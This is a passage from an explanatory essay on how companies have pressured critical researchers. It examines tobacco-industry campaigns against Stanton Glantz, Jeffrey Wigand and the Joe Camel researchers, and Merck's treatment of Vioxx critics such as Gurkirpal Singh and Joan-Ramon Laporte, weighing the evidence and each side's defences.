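A company is entitled to point out an error it can demonstrate, and the drafters said that the advertisements would embarrass scientists whose methods and conclusions were "demonstrably wrong". But they left open whose name the advertisements would carry. They also objected to Glantz's grant as "anti-business and anti-jobs", which is not a scientific flaw.

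Landman and Glantz match each proposal to an actual event and conclude that Philip Morris carried out the plan. That can't be right for the journal letters, because *Circulation* printed them in 1991, about three years before anyone wrote the plan. The drafters were evidently writing down methods the industry already used. The later events fit the plan better.

### The attempt to end the grant

One of the grant's five parts compared the tobacco industry's donations to state legislators with the legislators' behaviour on tobacco issues. In February 1995 Marty Ronhovdee, a researcher for the American Smokers Alliance, circulated a report that described the grant as a "witch hunt" and a diversion of money from cancer research. Philip Morris had spent $10,000 to bring 40 smokers to the group's first meeting. The company later gave the group a mailing list of 10,000 names and at least $35,000.

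On 14 March an advertisement in *The Washington Times* attacked Glantz and the grant, and asked readers to cut it out and post it to their member of Congress. The sponsor was the 130/10 Club, supposedly a group of citizens who gave $10 a month to expose government waste. Steve Handman, who ran the club, was also president of the American Smokers Alliance. A Philip Morris representative told *USA Today* that the company had nothing to do with "this Glantz effort." Landman and Glantz cite no order from Philip Morris for the advertisement, so the denial may have been literally true, but the company was funding the American Smokers Alliance.

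The same complaints soon appeared elsewhere. The public television programme *Technopolitics* spent half an hour on the grant. Philip Morris had given its broadcaster $630,000 between 1993 and 1995 to support the programme. One guest, the economist Thomas DiLorenzo, described the grant as the government "paying citizens to spy on other citizens." He then made the case against the grant in *National Review*, which identified him only as a professor, although he had worked on several tobacco industry projects. That August his co-author billed R.J. Reynolds $150,000 for their work on a book, *CancerScam*, that said Glantz was "getting rich" from tax money.

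One argument suggests that the material came from a common source. The Philip Morris drafters had noted that Common Cause, a campaign group, already published studies of political donations at no cost to the public. In May 1995 the *Washington Times* said in an editorial that the cancer institute could have requested one for the price of a 32-cent stamp and saved taxpayers $599,999.68. An editorial writer might have thought of this independently, but the point is unusually specific.

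The most serious threat came from Congress. John Porter, an Illinois Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that set the cancer institute's budget, and his district included the headquarters of Kraft Foods, which Philip Morris then owned. In August 1995 the House passed a spending bill accompanied by a committee report that withheld further money for the study of donations. A few days later, someone in Philip Morris's Washington office asked in a memo who would be "the industry's horse in the Senate" to "push what we got in the House". Although lobbyists may exaggerate their victories, this memo was written to colleagues, not the public, and it is the best evidence in the affair that the industry was behind the move against Glantz.

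A person could reasonably have opposed this part of the grant. The committee said that a cancer agency should not be funding the research, though it was not judging the research's merits. But the US Surgeon General had called in 1989 for research on tobacco lobbying and its effects on health policy. Removing the money would have stopped the study without showing that anything in it was wrong.

Glantz found out because the sister of one of his staff was an intern for a subcommittee member. He alerted his colleagues, and health organisations and academics across the country wrote to Congress. On 16 October, 29 prominent physicians and academics, including former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, defended him in an advertisement in *The New York Times*. John Seffrin, president of the American Cancer Society, organised pressure on Porter in his home district.

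In April 1996 the cancer institute's director told the subcommittee that the agency had stopped funding the study of donations. It moved that money to the other parts of Glantz's grant, so he lost nothing overall, and the American Cancer Society gave him $74,000 to continue the study. The industry had pushed the agency to drop the study but had failed to stop the research. In August lobbyists from Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds were still discussing with congressional staff how to block such grants.

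### A hired critique and a lawsuit

Glantz had also annoyed the industry with a 1994 study, written with Lisa Smith, of towns that banned smoking in restaurants. They found no significant change in the restaurants' revenues. Tobacco companies had been warning restaurant owners that such bans would drive customers away, and Philip Morris staff noted with concern that people considered the study credible.

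In 1997 the National Smokers Alliance, which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller had created for Philip Morris, paid an economist, Michael Evans, $10,000 to criticise Glantz and Smith's study. Evans presented his critique at the group's press conference without submitting it to the *American Journal of Public Health*, which had published the study. Thomas Humber, the group's president, wrote to the president of the University of California that the critique was serious enough to justify asking Glantz and Smith to return public money. His letter resembled the one to a dean that the Philip Morris drafters had proposed.

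Humber also asked the journal's editor, Mervyn Susser, to reopen the study for review. Susser had an interest in defending an article from his own journal, but he sent the critique to peer reviewers before writing in an editorial that Evans had used "scientifically inadmissible manipulations of data to obtain a desired result." Glantz and Smith published minor corrections that did not affect their conclusions.

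Humber next invited the Alliance's Californian members to join a new organisation, Californians for Scientific Integrity. He promised them they would not have to write letters, attend meetings or pay anything. On 1 July 1997 the organisation sued the University of California and two state departments, alleging that Glantz had intentionally misrepresented the restaurant data. A court dismissed the case in November because there was no legal basis for a claim against the university, and the organisation's appeals failed. The court did not decide whether the restaurant study was right. During the case, university staff spent a lot of time on document demands, sworn testimony and court filings.

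The epidemiologist James Enstrom has accused Glantz of the same kind of behaviour. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he writes that Glantz used false and misleading statements in a campaign to discredit him after Enstrom published a paper on second-hand smoke in the *BMJ*. The tobacco industry had paid for part of Enstrom's research.

### Hirayama and the hidden counter-study

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to smokers were more likely to die of lung cancer than those married to non-smokers. The tobacco industry had long defended smoking as an adult's own choice, but these women had not chosen to smoke. According to *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, tobacco companies enlisted friendly scientists to discredit his results, but failed.

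The companies also commissioned a study of Japanese wives to counter his. It examined whether some of the women who called themselves non-smokers really smoked. If smokers' wives were more likely to smoke in secret, that could explain some of their extra lung cancer. The question was legitimate, and a new study was a proper way to answer it. But the companies hid their control of it, so readers didn't know that an interested party had shaped it.

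The people who design a study can influence its results without falsifying anything. *Tobacco industry efforts at discrediting scientific knowledge of environmental tobacco smoke* (2001), a review of internal documents, found that industry lawyers had a large role in deciding which research to pursue, and that companies kept unfavourable work by their own scientists from the public. The 16 Cities Study measured people's exposure to smoke at work and at home. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, write that R.J. Reynolds originated this study and kept substantial control of it, as part of a plan to block a federal rule on smoke in workplaces. The published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not.

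Suppose half the workers are in smoke-free offices and breathe no smoke, while the other half breathe ten units a day, for an average of five. Anyone who sees only the average will think smoky offices are half as bad as they are and can't tell how much a smoking ban would help. Barnes and colleagues were able to separate the two groups because the data were available. They concluded that smoke-free rules would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

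### The dossier on Jeffrey Wigand

The case against Jeffrey Wigand was more personal because he was a witness. Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, in 1989. The company fired him in March 1993. He later said that it manipulated the effect of nicotine, that a company lawyer had removed discussion of safer cigarettes from the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that the company kept the flavouring coumarin in its pipe tobacco after research had linked it to cancer in animals. He also said that Thomas Sandefur, the former chief executive, had lied to Congress about whether he believed nicotine was addictive. Company lawyers denied Wigand's account.

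Wigand told his story to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in August 1995, but the network held back the interview because it feared a lawsuit. In November he testified for Mississippi, which was suing the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Brown & Williamson sued him that month for breach of contract, theft and fraud (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court quashes "60 Minutes" subpoenas in tobacco case*, 1996).

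The company also hired a detective agency, Investigative Group Inc., and a New York publicist, John Scanlon. Detectives turned up at the home of an old friend of Wigand's, visited his first wife and tried to find his adult daughter, according to Time's *Tobacco Blues*. They produced a dossier of about 500 pages. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) lists some of its headings, including "Unlawful Activity", "Lies Under Oath" and "Mental Illness". The dossier contained accusations that he had shoplifted, beaten his wife and lied on his résumés, and a note that he had once returned an allegedly damaged knife to the seller.

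In late January 1996 the company's side gave the dossier to *The Wall Street Journal*, which investigated the claims. 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996) quoted the newspaper's conclusions that many of the serious allegations were backed by "scanty or contradictory evidence" and that the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was "demonstrably untrue." Gordon Smith, a lawyer for the company, told the programme that this was "dead wrong" and that the dossier had no material inaccuracies.

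The journalists had help and interests of their own. Brenner reports that Jack Palladino, an investigator working for Wigand's lawyer, spent seven hours reviewing the charges with the *Journal*'s reporter. *60 Minutes* had once hired Wigand as a consultant, for $12,000 by Smith's account, and wanted viewers to believe its interview. Scanlon had been a consultant to *Vanity Fair*, which published Brenner's article. None of this makes the *Journal*'s verdict wrong, and a false claim about a guilty plea is easy to check. Brenner says nobody at Brown & Williamson had verified the dossier before handing it over.

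Some of the accusations against Wigand had some basis. His wife filed for divorce and cited spousal abuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reports his lawyer's statement that the accusers had withdrawn their charges of shoplifting, spousal abuse and unpaid child support. Accusers withdraw charges for many reasons, so the withdrawals don't establish what happened.

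Brown & Williamson's spokesman, Joe Helewicz, denied that "putting out fact about a person who is lying about you" was a smear. His objection had some merit, because Wigand was asking people to believe his account of private conversations with Sandefur, so his honesty mattered. The dossier also described contradictions in Wigand's testimony about fire-safe cigarettes, which a court could reasonably have asked him about. Wigand replied that he had still been under a severance agreement when he first testified, and that he had later studied more documents.

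Most of the dossier, including the item about a returned knife, had nothing to do with tobacco and no bearing on whether Brown & Williamson had used coumarin in pipe tobacco. Company papers that *60 Minutes* obtained showed that the company used it in one pipe tobacco until at least 1992. The dossier also left out the good appraisals Wigand had received in his first three years. After his dismissal, the company's personnel director had even signed a letter praising his technical knowledge, though Smith said Wigand's lawyer had negotiated it.

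The campaign had mixed results with journalists. A Louisville television station broadcast some of the accusations, shocking Wigand's students and colleagues at the school where he was then teaching. Scanlon told Don Hewitt, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, for weeks that Wigand was "a bad guy", and Hewitt at first half believed it. Hewitt then decided the campaign itself belonged in the story. Brown & Williamson's lawsuit lasted until June 1997, when a wider agreement between the industry and the states freed Wigand from it, according to PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco*.

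### Subpoenas over Joe Camel

R.J. Reynolds went to court to get researchers' files. In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published three studies of Joe Camel, the cartoon character in the company's cigarette advertisements. A team led by Paul Fischer of the Medical College of Georgia found that nearly all six-year-olds recognised the character, about as many as knew the Disney Channel logo. Joseph DiFranza's team found that Camel's share of the youth market rose from 0.5 to 32.8 per cent after the campaign began.

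*Science and Subpoenas* (Fischer, 1996) is Fischer's own account of what followed. In a newspaper interview, the chief executive of R.J. Reynolds called the researchers biased and said Fischer had studied 23 people. Fischer gives the true number as 229 in one place and 239 in another. On 27 March 1992 he received a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. A Californian named Janet Mangini was suing R.J. Reynolds because its Joe Camel merchandise carried no health warnings, and the company wanted Fischer's notes, correspondence and raw data for its defence. It also demanded the names and telephone numbers of the children in the study, aged three to six, although Fischer had promised their parents confidentiality.

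A company spokeswoman said that some scientists had reported research they never did, and that the company wanted to contact the participants. An independent panel could have inspected the records for this kind of fraud, which does happen, without giving children's names to a tobacco company. R.J. Reynolds could also have repeated the study, which Fischer thought would take several weeks and cost a few thousand dollars. *Advertising Age*, a trade magazine that had doubted the research, commissioned its own survey and found that the campaign was highly effective with children under 13.

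The Georgia courts blocked the subpoena. In *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. Fischer* (1993), the Georgia Court of Appeals reasoned that Mangini's claim was about missing warnings, not whether the advertisements influenced children, so Fischer's findings were irrelevant. R.J. Reynolds had a slightly better argument than Fischer admits, because Mangini's complaint quoted two other articles from the same issue of the journal, and the company said that one of her witnesses might rely on Fischer's.

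The victory didn't protect Fischer for long. His college had refused to help him, saying Georgia's public-records law would require it to release the files anyway. When one of its lawyers said so in a local newspaper, R.J. Reynolds promptly requested the files under that law. Fischer writes that the college gave him 48 hours to comply, that its lawyer threatened him with suspension and that its president said he could be arrested, although another college lawyer had earlier written that his fear of harassment was "well founded". He deposited the documents with a court and resigned in December 1993. The following July a judge released them to the company. By then the state had changed the law, so the company had agreed to have the children's names removed.

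DiFranza handed over his files. According to Fischer's account, they included a letter in which DiFranza had proposed to a colleague a project that would produce "a couple of smoking guns to bring to the national media." R.J. Reynolds gave the letter to the press as proof of bias and fraud. The letter suggests that DiFranza knew what he hoped to find, which is a reason to examine his methods carefully. But it doesn't show that he made anything up, and many honest scientists would be embarrassed by something in their old letters.

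A paid consultant to the company also accused Fischer of scientific fraud in messages to his colleagues and to the college's president. The college did not act on the accusations. The University of Massachusetts received a similar letter about DiFranza and opened misconduct hearings, which cleared him. Fischer learned about the letter and hearings from DiFranza, not from the university.

Fischer believed that R.J. Reynolds meant to exhaust him and discourage other scientists. He quotes a memo by a company lawyer, J. Michael Jordan, who wrote that the way to win was to make the other side spend all its money. Jordan was describing lawsuits by smokers, not research subpoenas, so the memo shows the company's general approach to litigation rather than its intentions toward Fischer.

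Subpoenas don't always do this much damage, and Fischer says many are routine. The Daily Tar Heel (2002) reported that several universities had received subpoenas for research documents in tobacco litigation, and that only North Carolina State had let anyone inspect its documents. An administrator there said most of the documents were already public and that she saw no real threat to academic freedom.

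Mangini's lawsuit eventually forced R.J. Reynolds to produce its own files as well. The *Mangini report* (2014) uses them to argue that the company's marketing staff knew Joe Camel's real target, and that the company had misled Congress and the public about it.

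## What did Merck do to doctors who questioned Vioxx?

Merck also had to hand over internal files after thousands of people who had taken Vioxx sued the company over heart attacks and strokes. The Vioxx critic whose case is best documented began as one of Merck's paid lecturers, whereas the tobacco companies had treated Glantz as an enemy from the start.

Merck sold Vioxx mainly for arthritis pain. Tigar (2016), in *The Vioxx Litigation*, explains that older painkillers such as naproxen block both COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain, and COX-1, an enzyme that protects the stomach. Blocking COX-1 can cause severe stomach bleeding. Vioxx blocked only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, and its main advantage was supposed to be safety.

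In March 2000 Merck received the results of VIGOR, a trial in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. The Vioxx group had about half as many stomach bleeds but more heart attacks. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. A Merck memo made public in 2005 showed that at least two of the article's authors had known since July 2000 that the Vioxx figure was 20.

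The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show which drug was responsible for the gap. Merck concluded that naproxen had protected the heart. This was reasonable, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot, and Merck's scientists had worried as early as 1996 that Vioxx would look bad beside such drugs for this reason. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, about 20 heart attacks would have been expected in each group, so naproxen must have prevented 16 of them, or 80 per cent. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to protect the heart, prevents about a third at most. Chance could have exaggerated the difference, since there were only four heart attacks in the naproxen group. Still, reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, did not think naproxen could explain the whole difference, according to testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's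 *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a November 2004 hearing.

Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, at first blamed Vioxx for the heart problems seen in the VIGOR trial. He wrote to colleagues in 2000 that the problems "are clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked, according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*, the company's general counsel, Kenneth Frazier, replied that Scolnick had written this on the day the results arrived, and that Merck then checked two placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients and found no extra risk. Scientists should change their minds when they see more data, but a doctor who worried about VIGOR in 2000 was taking a view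 that Scolnick himself had briefly held.

### The list of "problem" physicians

In 2009 Julian Burnside, a barrister for Australians suing Merck, read internal company emails to a court in Melbourne. One mentioned a "list of 'problem' physicians that we must, at a minimum, neutralise" (Moynihan, 2009, *Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to “neutralise” and “discredit” doctors*).

A similar list had already come up in 2005, at the first American trial over Vioxx. Mark Lanier, the lawyer for a Texan widow, questioned a Merck scientist about an email listing "36 physicians to neutralize" and recommended tactics for them. The sender wrote that some had "already been 'neutralized'" (Fox News, *Vioxx Plaintiff Targets Merck Marketing Team*).

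Merck staff circulated this email about two months after Vioxx went on sale in 1999, well before the VIGOR results, so the list cannot have been a response to the heart attacks in that trial. Moynihan notes that people began raising questions about the drug's safety in 1999, but also that competition was intense. Celebrex, a similar drug from Searle and Pfizer, had reached the market a few months earlier, and at least one doctor seems to have been listed because he favoured it.

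According to 6abc's *Civil suit on Vioxx uncovers fake articles* (2009), Merck's notes described a prominent Philadelphia rheumatologist as "Not quite anti-Merck" and a major advocate for Searle and Pfizer, but mentioned that he was willing to speak for Merck once Vioxx was launched. The word "NEUTRALIZED" appeared in bold under his name. Another doctor's entry included the phrase "Show me the money" and a note that Merck had given him $25,000 for a programme on treating arthritis. The notes also included a suggestion to "offer medical school grant".

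Neutralising some of these doctors seems to have meant hiring or funding them. This is bad for medicine, since patients and colleagues may not know why a critic has gone quiet. But it is close to the opposite of discrediting them, because a company that wants a doctor to lecture for it needs other doctors to respect him.

Merck's spokesman, Ronald Rogers, said that neutralising meant giving scientific data to a doctor who favoured a competing drug, in the hope of bringing him "back to a neutral position". Nancy Santanello, who ran Merck's epidemiology department, told the Texas jury much the same, though she added that she was not a marketing person. Their account fits the Philadelphia entry fairly well, but it doesn't explain the grants, because sharing data with a doctor doesn't require giving him $25,000.

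Santanello also had to explain the word "discredit", which a Merck employee had written next to the name of a doctor the company apparently thought it could not win over. She said it meant providing an alternative viewpoint, but that is not what the word means. If the marketing department had only wanted to send him Merck's data, it could have said so. Fox News did not report what, if anything, Merck did to the doctor afterwards.

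The most notorious phrase from the Australian trial came from an email, not the list of doctors, according to Rout's *Merck and Co drew up doctor hit list* in *The Australian*. Burnside read out an excerpt in which a Merck employee wrote, "We may need to seek them out and destroy them where they live." Burnside chose the excerpt, and one line does not show whether the employee meant it seriously. CBS News' *Merck Created Hit List to "Destroy," "Neutralize" or "Discredit" Dissenting Doctors* put "destroy" in its headline beside "neutralize" and "discredit", although the article lists only "neutralise", "neutralised" and "discredit" as the words next to doctors' names.

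### From paid speaker to critic

Merck's treatment of Gurkirpal Singh, a rheumatologist at Stanford University, is easier to follow because its staff wrote so many emails about him. Singh had worked on an influential study of how often older painkillers caused stomach bleeding, the problem Merck had developed Vioxx to solve. *Documents Suggest Merck Tried to Censor Vioxx Critics*, Prakash's report for the American broadcaster NPR, draws on documents from people working with the plaintiffs. Merck began to court Singh in the spring of 1998. Around the launch of Vioxx he gave 40 talks in seven months for up to $2,500 each, so he may have earned as much as $100,000.

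Singh told the Senate that he had strongly favoured the new class of drugs and that the VIGOR results "stunned" him. He described them as a 500 per cent increase in heart attacks. (Five times as many is an increase of 400 per cent, which is still large.) He asked Merck for the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths in each group, and for figures on high blood pressure and heart failure. By his account, Merck's staff assured him for months that the results would appear at the next scientific meeting, but they never did. He began raising the subject in his lectures, with a slide of a man hiding under a blanket to represent the missing data.

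In June 2000 at least 23 Merck executives discussed what to do about Singh. Terry Strombom, a business director in San Francisco, warned on 5 June that Singh "could impact us negatively if he chose to do so" and advised against cancelling all his programmes. The same day Heather Robertson, who coordinated the company's health education staff in the region, reported that Singh's main scientific contact at Merck, whom she called Kirsten, thought he gave a balanced presentation. Robertson wrote that Merck might not like to hear it, but "his information is scientifically accurate." Two weeks later Susan Baumgartner, a marketing manager for Vioxx, wrote that other speakers delivered "good messages" and that Merck should not risk supporting Singh's negative ones. Merck cancelled many of his talks.

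The cancellations are a problem mainly because Merck had been calling these lectures medical education. A company has no duty to keep paying a lecturer who criticises its product, but doctors came to these lectures to learn, often in hospitals and universities, and a speaker who keeps his bookings only while his message is favourable is really giving an advertisement. Robertson was passing on a colleague's opinion, so her email doesn't prove that Singh had every figure right. But Baumgartner objected to Singh's messages without claiming that they were false, and Merck's later description of his presentations as "irresponsibly anti-Merck and specifically anti-Vioxx" doesn't identify an error either.

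By July Singh was promoting Celebrex, and Pfizer was paying him. A Merck memo described him as "perceived as an advocate for Searle". His audiences needed to know about the payments. His prepared statement to the Senate mentions that Merck "and other drug companies" had sponsored some of his lectures. However, according to Prakash, Singh began requesting the VIGOR data before he changed allegiance. If he was exaggerating the danger for Pfizer's benefit, the full data would have shown it.

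Merck's sales force kept tracking him. On 26 July staff reported that he had presented sessions "very unfavorable to Vioxx" at nine meetings around Los Angeles in three days. A week later he took his concerns to the Department of Veterans Affairs, one of the country's largest drug buyers, and the department started asking Merck whether Vioxx was safe for the heart. The company responded properly by sending its most senior scientists to answer.

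Merck also referred Singh to Louis Sherwood, a senior vice-president who had once been chief of medicine at a medical school. Almost a dozen executives helped prepare a profile of Singh for Sherwood. One of them wrote on 4 October 2000 that he had more than 80 emails about dealings with Singh, and strongly encouraged colleagues to share his account only with people who needed it. David Rothman, a Columbia University specialist in medical professionalism who read the document for NPR, compared it to an FBI dossier. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rothman described the contents as Singh's opinions on Vioxx and the people he talked to. Brown & Williamson's detectives had collected accusations about Wigand's marriage and his alleged shoplifting, and Prakash reports nothing like that in Merck's profile.

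Singh said that around then, a friend inside Merck told him Sherwood was very powerful and was "going to crush" him. Singh is the only source for this account.

### The calls to Stanford and other universities

Sherwood called James Fries, a professor of medicine and Singh's superior at Stanford, at home on a Saturday. Nobody disputes the call or that Sherwood complained about Singh. *Allegations That Merck Threatened Researchers Who Expressed Doubts About Vioxx* (2005), a summary of reporting by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, reports that Fries said Sherwood called Singh "anti-Vioxx", suggested he would "flame out" and warned of "consequences for myself and for Stanford". Fries told NPR that the call made him think Merck might stop supporting research at Stanford if he did not rein Singh in.

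Sherwood has denied threatening anybody. In Prakash's follow-up report, *Merck Attempted to Quash Vioxx Criticism*, Merck lawyer Ted Mayer said that Sherwood, as a former head of medicine, was speaking "peer to peer" and giving a colleague his view of the science.

This account is hard to accept as it stands. Singh had asked for data and was giving the lectures, so a scientific argument about Vioxx should have gone to him. Fries, who said he had never spoken or written on the subject, had authority over Singh. Drummond Rennie, an editor at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, said academics would not have taken Sherwood's calls if he had not represented large research grants. If Rennie was right, Sherwood could have sounded threatening without mentioning money, and he and Fries could both be describing the call honestly.

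Fries looked into Singh's presentation, decided it was not biased, and wrote to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin. According to *Doc Critical of Merck*, on the website of a personal injury law firm, the letter is dated 9 January 2001 and accuses Merck's employees of having "systematically attacked" researchers and speakers in a way that "seriously impinges on academic freedoms." The Australian court heard that Fries had written in October 2000, but the January date fits better with Sherwood's reply, which came two weeks after it. Fries gave seven other examples of Merck complaining to a researcher's superior about bias against Vioxx, and reported that some of these researchers believed the complaints had hurt their careers.

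He was more restrained about himself, writing, "I suppose I was mildly threatened myself." Some of his later statements to journalists were stronger, but this one is probably the best guide to how the call struck him, because he wrote it before Vioxx became a national scandal.

Fries was mostly relaying what the other researchers had told him, but reporters followed up some of their cases. Lee Simon, then on the Harvard faculty, said that Sherwood had threatened to hurt his career if he kept lecturing about the risks of Vioxx. His superior, Steven Weinberger, confirmed that Sherwood had called, but said that the call had "nothing to do" with Simon's promotion and that Sherwood "was not at all threatening me." Weinberger's account doesn't rule out a threat to Simon in a separate conversation, but it is evidence against the idea that these calls could end careers. Merck's own documents provide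 evidence in the case of M. Thomas Stillman, at the University of Minnesota. A sales executive described Stillman in an email as a "vocal adversary of Merck and Vioxx", and a memo recorded that Sherwood had complained to Stillman's boss.

In a memo to his superior dated 23 January 2001, quoted by OpEdNews, Sherwood wrote that Merck had no "orchestrated campaign or specific program" for dealing with "problem individuals". He said he became involved only when other department heads had failed to "balance" a critic. If that is how it worked, department heads passed critics they could not persuade to a senior vice-president who telephoned the critics' employers. That was an organised process, though Merck may never have given it a name or a budget. The calls alleging bias were also aimed at Singh's standing with his employer, so his case fits the definition of a discrediting campaign much better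 than most of the 1999 list does.

Merck's reaction to the letter was better than its treatment of Singh. David Anstice, who ran the company's business in the Americas, phoned Fries, said that Sherwood's behaviour was "not the norm" and promised to act. Sherwood's successor, John Yates, apologised to Stillman, and Simon said that Yates told him it "would never happen again". Singh testified that the threats stopped immediately, and that Merck's scientists had since treated him with respect and, as far as he knew, hidden nothing from him. He was criticising Merck's drug at the same hearing, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

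In 2001 the cardiologist Eric Topol and two colleagues published an analysis of heart risks with Vioxx and similar drugs in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Topol refused to work for either side in the later lawsuits, according to Tigar, so juries watched a recording of his sworn testimony. He said that Alise Reicin, a Merck research executive, had told him he would be "embarrassed" if he published, because he did not have all the data. He also said that Gilmartin telephoned the chairman of his hospital's board in October 2004, just after Merck withdrew the drug, to ask why Topol was targeting Vioxx. If Topol is right, Gilmartin, the chief executive, made a call similar to the ones he had earlier stopped Sherwood from making. Reicin's warning could have been ordinary scientific criticism, and would have been helpful if she had then given Topol the missing data. But the chairman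 of a hospital's board was in no position to correct an analysis of clinical trials.

### The lawsuit in Spain

In July 2002 *Butlletí Groc*, a small Catalan bulletin that gives doctors independent information on drugs, published an article on Vioxx and Celebrex with "scientific fraud" in its title. The article drew on commentaries that the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* had published about the main trials of the two drugs. Merck's Spanish subsidiary, Merck Sharp & Dohme (MSD), sent the editor, the pharmacologist Joan-Ramon Laporte, a correction it had written and wanted him to print. When he refused, MSD sued him and the Catalan Institute of Pharmacology, which published the bulletin.

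According to Bosch in *Spanish scientist cleared*, MSD complained of "falsities" and "extremely serious false accusations against rofecoxib" (Vioxx). The company had some reason to be angry, because the word "fraud" accused the people behind the trials of dishonesty. But it was asking a court to make an independent bulletin publish the company's own text about its product, which went further than seeking an apology for one word.

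In January 2004 a judge in Madrid, Maria Victoria Salcedo, rejected MSD's demands and ordered it to pay the legal costs, saying that the company had known of the drug's cardiovascular risks (The Irish Times' *Medical journals raising doubts over four years*). Butlletí Groc (2004) complained that the court had refused to admit a letter in which the FDA warned the company about its promotion of Vioxx, so Laporte won without some of his stronger evidence. Rejecting the demand for a correction did not prove fraud or make the bulletin's title fair.

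Laporte was on the programme for the annual meeting of Spain's family doctors that March, and MSD asked the organisers to remove him. When they refused, the company withdrew about $140,000 in funding. MSD had just lost a court case in which it had the chance to show a judge what was wrong with Laporte's article. The company was free to withdraw its money, but the timing makes it difficult to see this as a dispute about accuracy.

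### How Merck defended itself

Merck told NPR that it had done nothing wrong. More broadly, it maintained that it had disclosed its research, had reason to believe Vioxx was safe for the heart, and withdrew the drug voluntarily when a later placebo-controlled trial showed otherwise. The company also had a lot at stake in the argument over VIGOR. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, notes that Merck was applying to the FDA at the time for permission to sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis.

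Merck argued in press releases that naproxen explained the VIGOR figures. But after an FDA committee voted in February 2001 that doctors should hear about the risks found in the trial, Merck told its sales representatives not to bring it up. If a doctor asked, they were to answer, "I cannot discuss the study with you," according to *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (2005), which Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, based on about 20,000 pages of company documents. A training game called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" included cards that read "DODGE!" Frazier said that these cards let a team pass on a question, and that the game taught staff to answer doctors in language the FDA had approved.

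This defence had some merit. Drug companies have to be careful about what their sales staff say beyond the official label, and Merck did tell representatives to have doctors send their questions to headquarters. But they also carried a "Cardiovascular Card", which suggested that Vioxx might be 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card left out VIGOR and relied on data that the FDA considered unsuitable for judging safety. A company that was only being cautious would not have handed it out. In September 2001 the FDA told Merck in a warning letter that its claim of a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" was "simply incomprehensible". Waxman had seen no comparable documents from other companies and acknowledged that he could not say whether Merck behaved worse than its rivals.

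Merck's fullest defence came from an investigation that its board commissioned. John Martin, a former federal judge, and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton spent 20 months on the investigation, which cost Merck $21 million. In September 2006 they published a 183-page report with 1,400 pages of appendices. They found "no basis" for the claim that senior officials had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits, but they criticised "poor judgment and errors", including press releases and sales material that were not clear enough about heart risks, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. Merck announced that its senior management had "acted with integrity".

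Martin blamed the list of 36 doctors on Merck's marketing side. He did not excuse it, but he found no evidence that anyone in senior management had "encouraged or condoned" such practices. Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006) also quotes the investigators as saying they had not seen evidence that anyone followed the recommendations for turning doctors into advocates. That is a little surprising, given the note about a doctor who had received $25,000, though Merck may have made that grant before anyone wrote the recommendation.

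These findings about the list can't clear Merck over the telephone calls. Sherwood was a senior vice-president, and he made the calls himself.

Critics also doubted that lawyers paid by Merck could judge the company fairly. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer who was not involved in the litigation, told the Los Angeles Times (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*) that he knew of no firm that would have acted differently. "We're not paid to be impartial," he said. William Bowen, the board member who led the committee, answered that Merck had no influence on the conclusions, and that an earlier corporate investigation he had worked on with Martin had produced unfavourable findings. Readers can check the documents in the appendices, but they cannot tell how hard the investigators looked for evidence against senior managers.

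## Which methods recur across industries?

*The messenger under attack*, by Deyo, Psaty and colleagues, described similar pressure on researchers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997, almost four years before James Fries complained to Merck about its calls to researchers' superiors. According to *Shooting the Messenger*, the article described attackers with a financial interest in a treatment or in a medical view of an illness, who used misconduct allegations, the media, administrative complaints and legal pressure. In one case, a trial lawyer had sponsored a workshop that promoted using misconduct allegations against unwelcome findings.

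Manufacturers weren't the only ones who used these methods, as the lawyer's workshop suggests. In the early 1990s, after researchers argued against surgery for back pain, people with a financial interest in surgery tried to get a federal health research agency defunded, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why a lot of important research is not being done*.

Bruce Psaty, who co-wrote the 1997 article, had been a target himself. In March 1995 he told a small meeting in San Antonio that patients on calcium channel blockers, a newer and more expensive type of blood pressure drug, had more heart attacks than patients on older drugs. Deyo describes the response in *Bruce Psaty and the risks of calcium channel blockers*. Pfizer, which made one of the drugs, faxed a complaint to the dean of the medical school. A state legislator complained to the dean of public health, and company officials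 told the same dean that the work should not be published because it might prove wrong. Pfizer's lawyers used a public-records law to request nearly everything connected with the study, including data on individual patients. A prominent expert sent doctors across the country a letter attacking Psaty's work, and it became clear only later that Bayer, another manufacturer, had sponsored the letter.

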